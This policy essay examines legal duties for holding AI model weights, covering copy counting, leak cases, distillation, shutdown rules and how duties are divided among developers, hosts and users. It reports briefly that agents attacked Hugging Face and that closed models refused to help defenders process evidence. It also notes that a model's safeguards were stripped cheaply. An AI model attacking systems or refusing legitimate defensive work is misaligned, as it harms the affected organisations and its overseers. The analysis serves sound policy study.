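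Counting copies would catch a few kinds of theft. If a company should have 45 copies of a model and somebody walks out with a drive containing one, the staff will find only 44. If an employee secretly makes a copy and leaves it on the company's servers, they will find 46. But cloud systems often copy files automatically for backup and speed, so even an honest holder may not know how many copies it should have.

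Repeated inventories eventually reveal small thefts of uranium because the losses add up, but they don't reveal copying of model weights, even if someone makes a copy every six months, because the original weights are still there.

### Tiers, returns, recalls and deletion

Security tiers for nuclear material depend on quantity, but a thousand copies of a model in the same data centre are no more useful to a thief than one. A legislature could still use tiers, but would have to base them on what the model can do, or on how many places store it and how many people can access it. A company usually splits a large model across several chips, none of which holds a complete copy, so the law should count all the pieces under one company's control as one copy.

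Returning a thing normally ends the borrower's power over it. A customer who returns a hired car can no longer drive it. A contractor that has fine-tuned a model can return the new weights and sign a statement that it kept no copy, but the developer has no reliable way to check.

A recall works only if the maker knows who has the product and those people want to cooperate. A carmaker that finds a fault in its brakes can write to registered owners, who have a good reason to bring their cars in. A developer that finds that its model can help someone make a nerve agent could order its hosts and business customers to delete their copies, if its contracts allowed this. It could not contact people it didn't know about, and anyone who wanted to make a nerve agent would keep their copy.

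It is similarly hard to prove that weights have been destroyed. An inspector can watch a company shred a chip and cross its serial number off a list, but watching a company wipe a drive proves only that one copy of the weights is gone. A duty to delete weights therefore relies on the holder's honesty, and works best on companies that would lose a licence or a lot of business if caught lying.

### The chance that nobody loses a copy

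Because one stolen copy can be enough, the number of holders matters a great deal. If each of n holders has the same yearly chance p of losing a copy, and the losses are independent, then:

chance of no loss in a year = (1 − p)^n

Suppose each holder has an independent 2 percent chance of a loss each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. With three holders, the chance of a year without a loss is 0.98^3, or 94 percent. With 100 holders, it is 0.98^100, or 13 percent. A loss becomes more likely than not at 35 holders.

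| Number of holders | No loss in one year, at 2% each | No loss in five years, at 2% each | No loss in one year, at 0.2% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% | 98% |
| 100 | 13% | Less than 0.01% | 82% |

Making each of 100 holders ten times as secure lowers their combined risk about as much as cutting their number to ten. Three holders with a yearly risk of 2 percent each have the same combined risk as 100 holders with a yearly risk of about 0.06 percent each.

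Assuming that the holders' risks are independent can overstate or understate the chance of a loss. Suppose all 100 holders use the same cloud provider, and the only danger is a 2 percent chance each year of a break-in there that exposes every copy. The chance of a year without a loss is then 98 percent. Losing 100 shipments of pills at once would be much worse than losing one, but losing 100 copies of the weights is little worse than losing one copy. But an attacker who finds a way into one holder's systems may be able to use it on the next, which would raise everyone's risk.

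Real holders also differ in security. Suppose two of three holders have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and the third has 5.8 percent. The average is still 2 percent, and the chance of no loss is still about 94 percent. Perfect security at the two good holders would barely change that chance, but bringing the third up to their standard would raise it to 99.7 percent. An attacker who can choose a target will also look for the weakest holder, so a minimum standard for all holders is worth more than excellent security at most of them.

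The formula also leaves out incentives. A developer that loses control of its weights loses a trade secret that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A business customer with an early copy has much less to lose, and one of its employees might leak it for the attention.

### Leaks of closed models

In early 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for access to LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Soon afterwards, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had been giving the models to approved researchers and government organisations, so the leak probably began with one of them.

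Another leak came from a customer of the French company Mistral. In January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. In most tests it matched or beat Mistral's best open model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The employee had released a watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, with a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to a recipient. Mensch didn't ask for its removal, and joked that the poster might consider crediting Mistral. The files were still online when VentureBeat covered the story.

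The leakers published the files where everyone could see them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta or Mistral had first noticed a missing copy or a strange transfer. A later theft from Mistral seems to have come to light in a similar way. According to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said it had not affected its core systems. There is no sign that the hackers also got the weights of a finished model.

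People can also gain access to a closed model without getting its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, without permission through one of the company's suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Even if 3,000 people each had only a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 95 percent.

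Most of these incidents became public because someone wanted an audience or a buyer. An intelligence agency would want neither, so nobody can tell from the known cases how often thieves copy weights quietly, or whether 2 percent a year is too high or too low. The cases are better evidence about where leaks start. Both leaks of complete models probably began with people the developer had chosen to give a copy to, which supports a duty to check recipients.

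### What happens after release

Once anyone can download the weights, the number of holders grows quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, many of them presumably altered versions of others. Half of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

Meta used copyright law to try to limit the spread of LLaMA. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a company acting for Meta asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a project that it accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. The company claimed that most of the project's "forks", copies made by other users, also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. One notice could cover them all because GitHub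 ran the site that hosted them, but the notice did not affect the BitTorrent copies or the files already on people's disks.

Developers can attach conditions to a release, but these mainly restrain companies with something to lose. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that earn a lot from reselling access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has a fair chance of enforcing this because such companies can be located and have money to recover.

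The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months examining how American companies use open-weight models from China. In their November report, the chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Tracing these derivatives is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment", such as the Huawei radios that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks.

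Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises evidence on companies' use of Chinese models, which accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash told House committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, with "significant" defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it.

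Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. A drug regulator can follow sales records from one company to the next, but a free download can happen without a sale or a contract. The hosting site may keep download records, but they don't cover copies that downloaders pass on to others.

A developer's safeguards don't reliably survive release either. The committees describe a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that refused about 95 percent of harmful requests. Testers cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

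### Spread without a copy of the file

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, spreads some of a model's abilities without anyone taking the weights. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes it as sidestepping the logic of US export controls. It also sidesteps the logic of custody duties, because the original developer still has all its copies, a perfect record of access to the weight file would contain nothing unusual, and the other company has a file it made itself.

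In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that a Moonshot executive had denied such accusations the day before, crediting K3's progress to its own design. Some researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distill Fable 5. The model had been publicly available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and the company must have finished most of K3's training before then.

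The evidence that distillation happens is stronger than the case against K3 in particular. According to Bot Mutiny, three US security agencies concluded in September that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. The committees add that the developers used fraudulent accounts. The agencies have not shown how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation and how much from the developer's own research. Knowing this would matter a great deal for judging whether better account checks could have slowed the developers.

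Abilities also spread because other developers make similar discoveries. NTIA's 2024 *Recommendations* uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. NTIA expected restrictions to work best during this period, because an ability may be impossible to remove once an open model has it. A 2024 estimate cited by Özcan and colleagues put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

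For hacking, the gap in 2026 was near the short end of that range. The House committees report that Zhipu's latest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. So even if nobody stole Mythos Preview's weights, guarding them would have kept this level of hacking ability out of public hands for only about five months.

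That seriously limits what custody can achieve, but five months can be valuable. Anthropic had given the model to a small group of companies so they could strengthen their security before others had the same tools. If someone had stolen the model in the first week, those companies would have lost most of that time.

### Access logs in place of stock counts

Supporters of custody duties can answer the inventory problem by proposing that custodians monitor movement as well as stock. The nuclear regulations already take this approach. The alarms listed in eCFR's *§ 74.4 Definitions* include an indication of a flow of material "where there should be none", even if nobody has found anything missing.

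This test suits weights well because a server that runs a language model mostly sends out text, which is small compared with the weights. A thousand tokens take up about 5 kilobytes, so a million answers of that length come to about 5 gigabytes, or half a percent of a one-terabyte model. If the holder limits outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 gigabytes a day, copying out the full model would take 100 days. Staff would have time to notice, although a smaller or more heavily rounded model would take less time to copy.

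Logs of who opened the file, and when, would help investigators work out which copy leaked. But anyone who can edit a log can falsify it. A legislature could borrow the nuclear rule that separates accounting from production, so that employees who can copy the weights cannot change the records of copying. The log would still cover only the holder's own systems, so it might show the theft but not where the thief sent the file afterwards.

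Distillation calls for different records. According to ComplexDiscovery, lawsuits over distillation will probably depend on logs of customers' requests, account and payment records, and evidence of where the training data came from. The company that sells access to the model has the logs and the account and payment records, whether or not it holds the weights, so the duty to keep those records should apply to that company.

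### Guarding the first copy

The objection that models can be freely copied is weakest before a model is first stolen. While only three companies have a model, good security at each of them keeps it limited to those three, and no later law can restore that limit once it is lost. A security duty should therefore start during training, as soon as there is a partly finished version worth stealing.

Free copying is a reason for stricter custody before any weights leak. A nuclear plant that loses 100 grams of plutonium still has a chance of stopping the thief before he collects enough for a bomb, but a developer that loses one copy of its weights has no similar chance, because the thief already has the whole model. The comparison supports heavier security duties for weights than their price or physical size would suggest, as long as the model is dangerous enough to justify the cost.

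### Chips and the scale of misuse

People who have a model's weights still need hardware to run them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes open weights as usable by anyone "with access to the needed computing power". Running 1,000 copies of the one-terabyte model at once would take 8,000 of AMD's accelerators. Few criminals could buy that many unnoticed, especially if regulators tracked chips.

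This helps against misuse on a large scale, such as millions of personalised scam calls. It is much less useful against a group that needs a few hundred good answers about a pathogen, because one rented server would be enough. Cloud companies could check who rents their servers, but they would also need to know what the customer was running, and many customers have good reasons to keep that private.

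### A ban that only lawful companies obey

A law can still forbid companies to hold or use a model after it has spread, much as Britain's new offence applies to people who possess image generators made to produce child abuse images. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees recommend a narrower ban, which would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make it harder to overlook a renamed model like the one behind Cursor.

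DoorDash's evidence suggests that most companies could comply with a ban on a model. DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace a model built into a larger system, but thought it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. A ban could therefore change what millions of customers encounter, even while copies of the banned model still exist around the world.

How much this matters depends on the danger. The committees worry mainly about dependence on Chinese suppliers and about hidden flaws in software that lawful companies use, and a ban that binds those companies addresses both directly. It would do little to stop criminals, who are unlikely to obey a rule on which models to download. The committees also describe how someone broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a hacking tool that reportedly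 ran on a DeepSeek model.

A ban could also deprive defenders of useful tools. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain them. Leading American closed models had refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. A workable ban would need exceptions for security teams, and a small company would have to know about those exceptions before it was attacked.

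### SB 1047's shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or altered version that the developer controlled. Inside Global Tech lists this ability among the conditions for starting training, along with a safety plan and protections against theft.

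Suppose a developer has published a model's weights and has 20 copies on its own servers and one at a cloud host. It could comply with the shutdown duty by switching off its own 20 copies and ordering the host to stop the other, though even that copy might be outside its control if its contract gave it no power over the host. Copies that other people had made from the published weights would keep running, and the developer would not be in breach.

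This limit was sensible, because a developer cannot shut down copies on computers it doesn't control. But it also let a developer reduce its shutdown duty by publishing the model. The bill partly addressed this through other requirements. Foley & Lardner (2024) explain that an earlier version required developers to assess a model and put reasonable safeguards in place before any commercial or public use, so a developer would have had to consider the danger of publishing beforehand.

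The California bill also used control in its reporting rules. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, safety incidents that affected a covered model or a derivative they controlled. Theft or accidental release of the weights counted as an incident, but developers would not have had to track what strangers did with their own versions of the model.

The bill also covered machines outside the developer's control. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a duty on companies that run computing clusters to check their customers and be able to shut down any machines being used to train an advanced model. A cluster operator can switch off its machines no matter whose model is on them. If a legislature extended this duty from training models to running them, an operator could stop a stolen copy on a rented server, provided someone told the operator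 it was there.

In his veto message, Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" because the bill covered only large, expensive models (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He did not base the veto on the shutdown duty, but a shutdown rule for a model with published weights could also create a false sense of security if the public thinks the developer can shut down every copy.

Two later state laws, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, have no general duty to be able to shut a model down. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's requirement to report thefts that had not yet hurt anyone, under which officials would have learned of a theft while they might still have been able to limit the damage.

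Leading developers can shut down closed models without such a law, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The law would matter more for a developer that had never tested its off-switch, or that had sent copies to hosts without keeping the right to shut those copies down.

### Which duties still work

Free copying affects the five custody duties in the table very differently. For a closed model, the table assumes that the developer, hosts and other recipients are all known.

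| Duty | While the weights are closed | After open release | When others distil the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Works best before the first loss | No use for the published version, but still needed for unreleased ones | Protects the file but does not prevent distillation |
| Logging | Record who opens, copies or moves the file | Companies can record which models they use | Record customers' requests and accounts |
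| Loss reporting | Report thefts and unexplained transfers quickly | No loss left to report for that version | Report suspected campaigns |
| Checking recipients | Check each company before sending it a copy | Impossible for anonymous downloads | Check large customers before selling them access |
| Deletion | Useful, but nobody can prove that no copy remains | Binds lawful companies only | A court could order a company within its reach to delete the new model |

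Most of the duties in the last column apply to a company because it sells access. If the company also holds the weights, a single law could cover both roles, but the custody duty alone would not require it to check its customers.

The decision to publish a model needs its own rule, like the one in the European code. Özcan and colleagues would make release depend on a rigorous risk assessment and allow more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. The assessment should cover what people could do with the model after removing its refusals, since removing them can cost only a few thousand dollars.

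If a foreign intelligence agency steals a model's weights but doesn't share them, the legitimate holders should keep guarding their copies, because a second theft could still put the weights in the hands of criminals or on a public website. Their duties should end only when the model is so widely available that protecting another copy makes no difference. A regulator should decide when that point has been reached, because a holder paying for expensive security would be tempted to declare it too early.

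## Who each trigger reaches: one model and six actors

Suppose a developer finishes training the one-terabyte model in January. It uses the model only to write its own software, and it pays a cloud host to store an encrypted backup but keeps the key. In March a thief breaks into the developer's servers and copies the unencrypted weights. In June the developer starts selling access over a network, and a hospital uses it to summarise patient records. In September an engineering company buys a private copy, which it runs on chips rented from a cloud company. A year later the developer publishes the weights, and a small software firm downloads them and fine-tunes them into a legal assistant.

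The table shows which triggers reach each actor when that actor first appears in this story. It uses the EU's compute threshold, which the model passes, and a revenue test of $500 million a year with no other conditions. The column on compute and capability assumes the duty falls on whoever made the model.

| Actor | Holding a copy | Training compute or capability | Deployment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
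| Developer using the model internally | Yes | Yes | Usually not | If its other products sell well |
| Host with an encrypted backup | If it knows what the file is | No | No | If it is a large cloud company |
| Hospital with remote access | No | No | Not as a supplier, but it has duties as a user in the EU | If it belongs to a large group |
| Engineering company with a private copy | Yes | No | Not as a supplier, but it may have duties as a user in the EU | If it is large |
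| Software firm that fine-tunes a download | Yes | Only if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Once it offers the assistant to others | No |
| Thief | Yes | No | Only if he supplies the model to others | No |

The revenue column would change under California's and New York's frontier laws, which also require the company to have trained a frontier model. The example model is below their compute threshold, so none of the six actors would have duties under either law unless the developer had trained a larger model.

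### The host that cannot read its file

The host has every byte of the model but can't run it without the key, and neither could a thief who copied the backup. If each year there is a 2 percent chance that someone copies the backup and an independent 1 percent chance that the key leaks from the developer, the chance of both happening in the same year is 0.02 percent.

That figure understates the danger over time, because someone who steals a copy of the file this year can still use it if the key leaks in five years. The host should therefore have to report the theft of a file it cannot read. The developer could then encrypt the backup again with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, which would make the stolen file useless.

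The host has to know what it is storing to report a theft properly, so the law could require the developer to tell it. The host's other duties could be light while only the developer has the decryption key. They should become much heavier if the host starts running the model for customers, because the weights then have to be decrypted on its machines, and an intruder there might get everything at once.

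### The hospital that holds nothing

The hospital decides which staff use the model, what they use it for and whether a doctor checks the summaries. Most of the harm to its patients depends on those decisions, yet a rule triggered by holding the weights would not apply to the hospital.

European law does apply, and the hospital could take on more duties than it expects. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe six ways an organisation can become a provider under the EU AI Act. One is to use a general tool for a high-risk purpose. If the hospital's personnel department used the model for initial screening of a few job applications, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checked the results by hand.

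Hacker and Holweg also think an organisation should count as a model's provider if it puts its own name on the model. By that reasoning, a hospital that named the tool after itself would have a provider's duties, but one that called it "UnicornGPT" would not. Their proposal extends a rule written for high-risk systems. It seems unsuitable here because changing the name gives the hospital no more power over the model.

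### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

A duty is of little use if the person who has it can't prevent the harm. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the best-known theory of this problem in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, explains that Calabresi wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore put pressure on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost.

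Suppose criminals steal hospital passwords and use the model to write convincing scam emails, causing $1 million of harm a year. The hospital could stop nearly all of this for $50,000 by requiring staff to enter a code from their phones when they log in. The developer could achieve the same for $400,000 by investigating unusual logins. The hospital is the cheapest cost avoider, so it should have the duty. If the cheapest precaution cost $2 million, then under the theory the harm would not be worth preventing. Calabresi would then want to spread the victims' losses, for example through insurance.

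Calabresi asks how society should reduce the cost of accidents. Coleman once worked within this framework but came to think it left out the most important part of accident law. He thinks the law should ask whether one person wronged another by failing to take proper care, and therefore owes them a remedy. If the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, he has wronged its patients, even if the developer could have prevented the theft with a $100 lock. This objection matters more for deciding who should pay compensation than for deciding who should guard a server, because a security rule applies before anyone has been hurt.

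Coleman also points out that the parties to a lawsuit may not include the cheapest cost avoider. A statute can deal with this by naming the duty-bearer in advance, but legislators then have to work out who the cheapest cost avoider is.

It can be hard to tell who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of a model that offers plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the product could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the advice. The paper quotes the health law scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who concluded that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider" when medical AI causes harm.

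The case for placing duties on the user is clearer when the user has specialist knowledge. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) argues that a stockbroker using a general model is far better placed than its developer to prevent breaches of securities law. Similarly, a hospital knows its patients and procedures. But the hospital cannot fix a model that invents drug doses, so the developer still needs its own duties.

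The theory fits the security of weights less well. It works best when one party's precaution makes another's unnecessary, as with the hospital's login codes. If the developer and the engineering company each have an unencrypted copy, better security at one doesn't protect the other's copy, so both should have the duty.

### Finding the actors

A regulator also has to be able to find whoever bears the duty. For each actor, the table shows whether a regulator could find them and what they could prevent at a reasonable cost.

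| Actor | Can a regulator find them? | What they can prevent at reasonable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, but perhaps not the internal model | Theft from its servers, and some dangerous abilities before anyone else has a copy |
| Host | Yes | Theft of the backup |
| Hospital | Yes | Stolen logins and reliance on unchecked answers |
| Engineering company | Yes, through its contracts for the model and the chips | Theft of its copy and misuse by its staff |
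| Software firm | Often only when it starts selling | Deliberate removal of safeguards |
| Thief | Rarely | All the harm he causes, by leaving the model alone |

The thief can prevent harm more easily than anyone, because he only has to delete the file. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that, for deliberate misuse, the theory may point to the user. But they also cite evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. A longer maximum sentence would therefore probably do little to deter a thief who expects never to be found.

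The cloud company that rents chips to the thief may be the cheapest cost avoider that officials can reach. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that cloud companies already measure customers' chip use to bill them, and can cut off access immediately. The largest are also based in the United States. But the thief could rent chips in another country. Closer monitoring might also expose honest customers' trade secrets, and officials might use this power to cut off companies they disliked.

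Firms that modify models pose a different problem, because they are numerous and can be hard to identify. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could get a list of those customers from Microsoft, but nobody has such a list for everyone who has downloaded an open model.

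### Proposals for dividing the duties

Teichmann would divide duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can act. The hospital largely meets these criteria. It controls how doctors use the summaries, can foresee that busy doctors will trust them too much, saves money by using them and can train its staff. It should therefore supervise how the summaries are used, although Curl and Rozenshtein mention the criticism that human reviewers may approve whatever the AI produces.

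Teichmann's principles can also conflict. The software firm controls its fine-tuning and profits from the result, but it may lack the experts or equipment to test whether the model has become better at designing pathogens. Teichmann would leave fundamental improvements to the original developer and ask a small modifier to document its changes and test its narrower use. This is sensible for a firm building a legal assistant, but would be too lenient for one that had deliberately removed the model's refusals.

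Hacker and Holweg try to deal with such cases by proposing a second test alongside the EU's compute rule for modifiers. A firm would become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, or if "consequence scanning", a structured review of possible consequences, revealed major new risks. A company that connects a model to its ordinary archive would normally not become a provider, but one that connects it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would.

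Williams and colleagues suggest a test for anyone who modifies a model that was already regulated. The modifier would have to register if it had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards in a significant way, or if it had another reason to think the change could have created an unacceptable risk. A warning from the original developer could be such a reason. The modifier would also have to show that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with it.

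These two proposals could treat the legal assistant differently. Suppose the firm trains it on news reports about court cases and it starts accusing innocent people of crimes. Hacker and Holweg discuss a very similar example and would make the firm a provider, at least for the basic duties. Under the other test, the firm might have no duties, because it left the safeguards alone and had no reason to expect a danger serious enough to count as unacceptable. The narrower test would suit a law on catastrophic risks, while the broader one would suit a law that also protects people's reputations.

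Both depend heavily on the modifier's honesty. But fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, so even an honest modifier may not realise it has a duty. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the original model and the modifier test the new version in its intended setting. If only the new version gave a dangerous answer, the modification would be the likely cause.

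Under the EU's guidelines, a modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This keeps the burden in proportion to the change, but the danger may come from combining a small change with an ability the original model already had.

Williams and colleagues would not impose their test yet. They found few verified cases of harm from modified models, and recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules that make original developers plan for modifications. Governments would regulate modifiers directly if those measures proved inadequate. Waiting avoids burdening thousands of harmless firms, but the evidence needed to justify regulation might come from a serious attack.

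### Three triggers in one law

A legislature could use a different trigger for each task. It could select models by their training compute or a high score on a capability test. Anyone who held a usable copy of a selected model would have security duties until its weights became widely available. Anyone who controlled how people use the model would have to supervise that use.

In January the developer would have to guard the weights and supervise its internal use of the model. It would also have to tell the host that the backup contained a selected model, and the host would have to log access and report any theft. From June the hospital would have to protect its accounts and supervise its staff, but it would not have to guard the weights because it would not have them.

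The engineering company would have duties covering security and use. The cloud company that owns the chips it runs on would also need security duties, because the weights are in the memory of the cloud company's machines. The law could make the cloud company responsible for the building and hardware, and the engineering company responsible for its own software and accounts.

The weights are already public when the software firm downloads them, so guarding that version achieves nothing. The firm would have duties over how it offered the assistant, and might have to register if it removed safeguards. If it made an unpublished version much more dangerous than the original, the regulator should be able to select that version separately and require the firm to guard it.

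The thief would ignore these obligations. But if police found the weights on his computer, prosecutors could charge him with illegally holding a selected model, even if they could not prove that he carried out the break-in.

### The cost and the gaps

Adding security duties for every holder would be expensive. Suppose ten developers have selected models, and each has three hosts and 20 customers with private copies, with no host or customer shared between developers. That makes 10 + 30 + 200 = 240 holders. If a yearly security audit costs $200,000, auditing all of them costs $48 million a year, compared with $2 million for the developers alone.

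If a stolen model would cause $10 billion in damage, the extra $46 million is worth spending only if it reduces the chance of a theft by at least 0.46 percentage points a year. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of fixing whatever the auditors find. Most of the total, $40 million, comes from private copies. Developers could avoid that cost by giving customers remote access instead, which would also leave fewer copies to steal. But some customers want a private copy so that they don't have to send confidential data to the developer.

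Duties triggered by use would reach far more organisations. Curl and Rozenshtein would build on existing agencies, such as those that regulate medical devices and employment, because these agencies already know their industries. A hospital might then have to report the same incident to a medical regulator and an AI regulator under different definitions. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs are especially hard on small firms, some of which may close or decide to ignore the rules.

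Errors also accumulate when one trigger depends on another. Suppose the test for selecting models identifies 90 percent of dangerous ones, and regulators can find the holders of 80 percent of the copies of each selected model. If every dangerous model has the same number of copies, the security duty in practice covers 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of all copies of dangerous models. If the test misses a dangerous model, no one who holds a copy has a security duty.

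A register of holders would make inspections easier, but a thief could also use it to find the weights. The regulator would have to keep it secret and guard it almost as carefully as the weights themselves.
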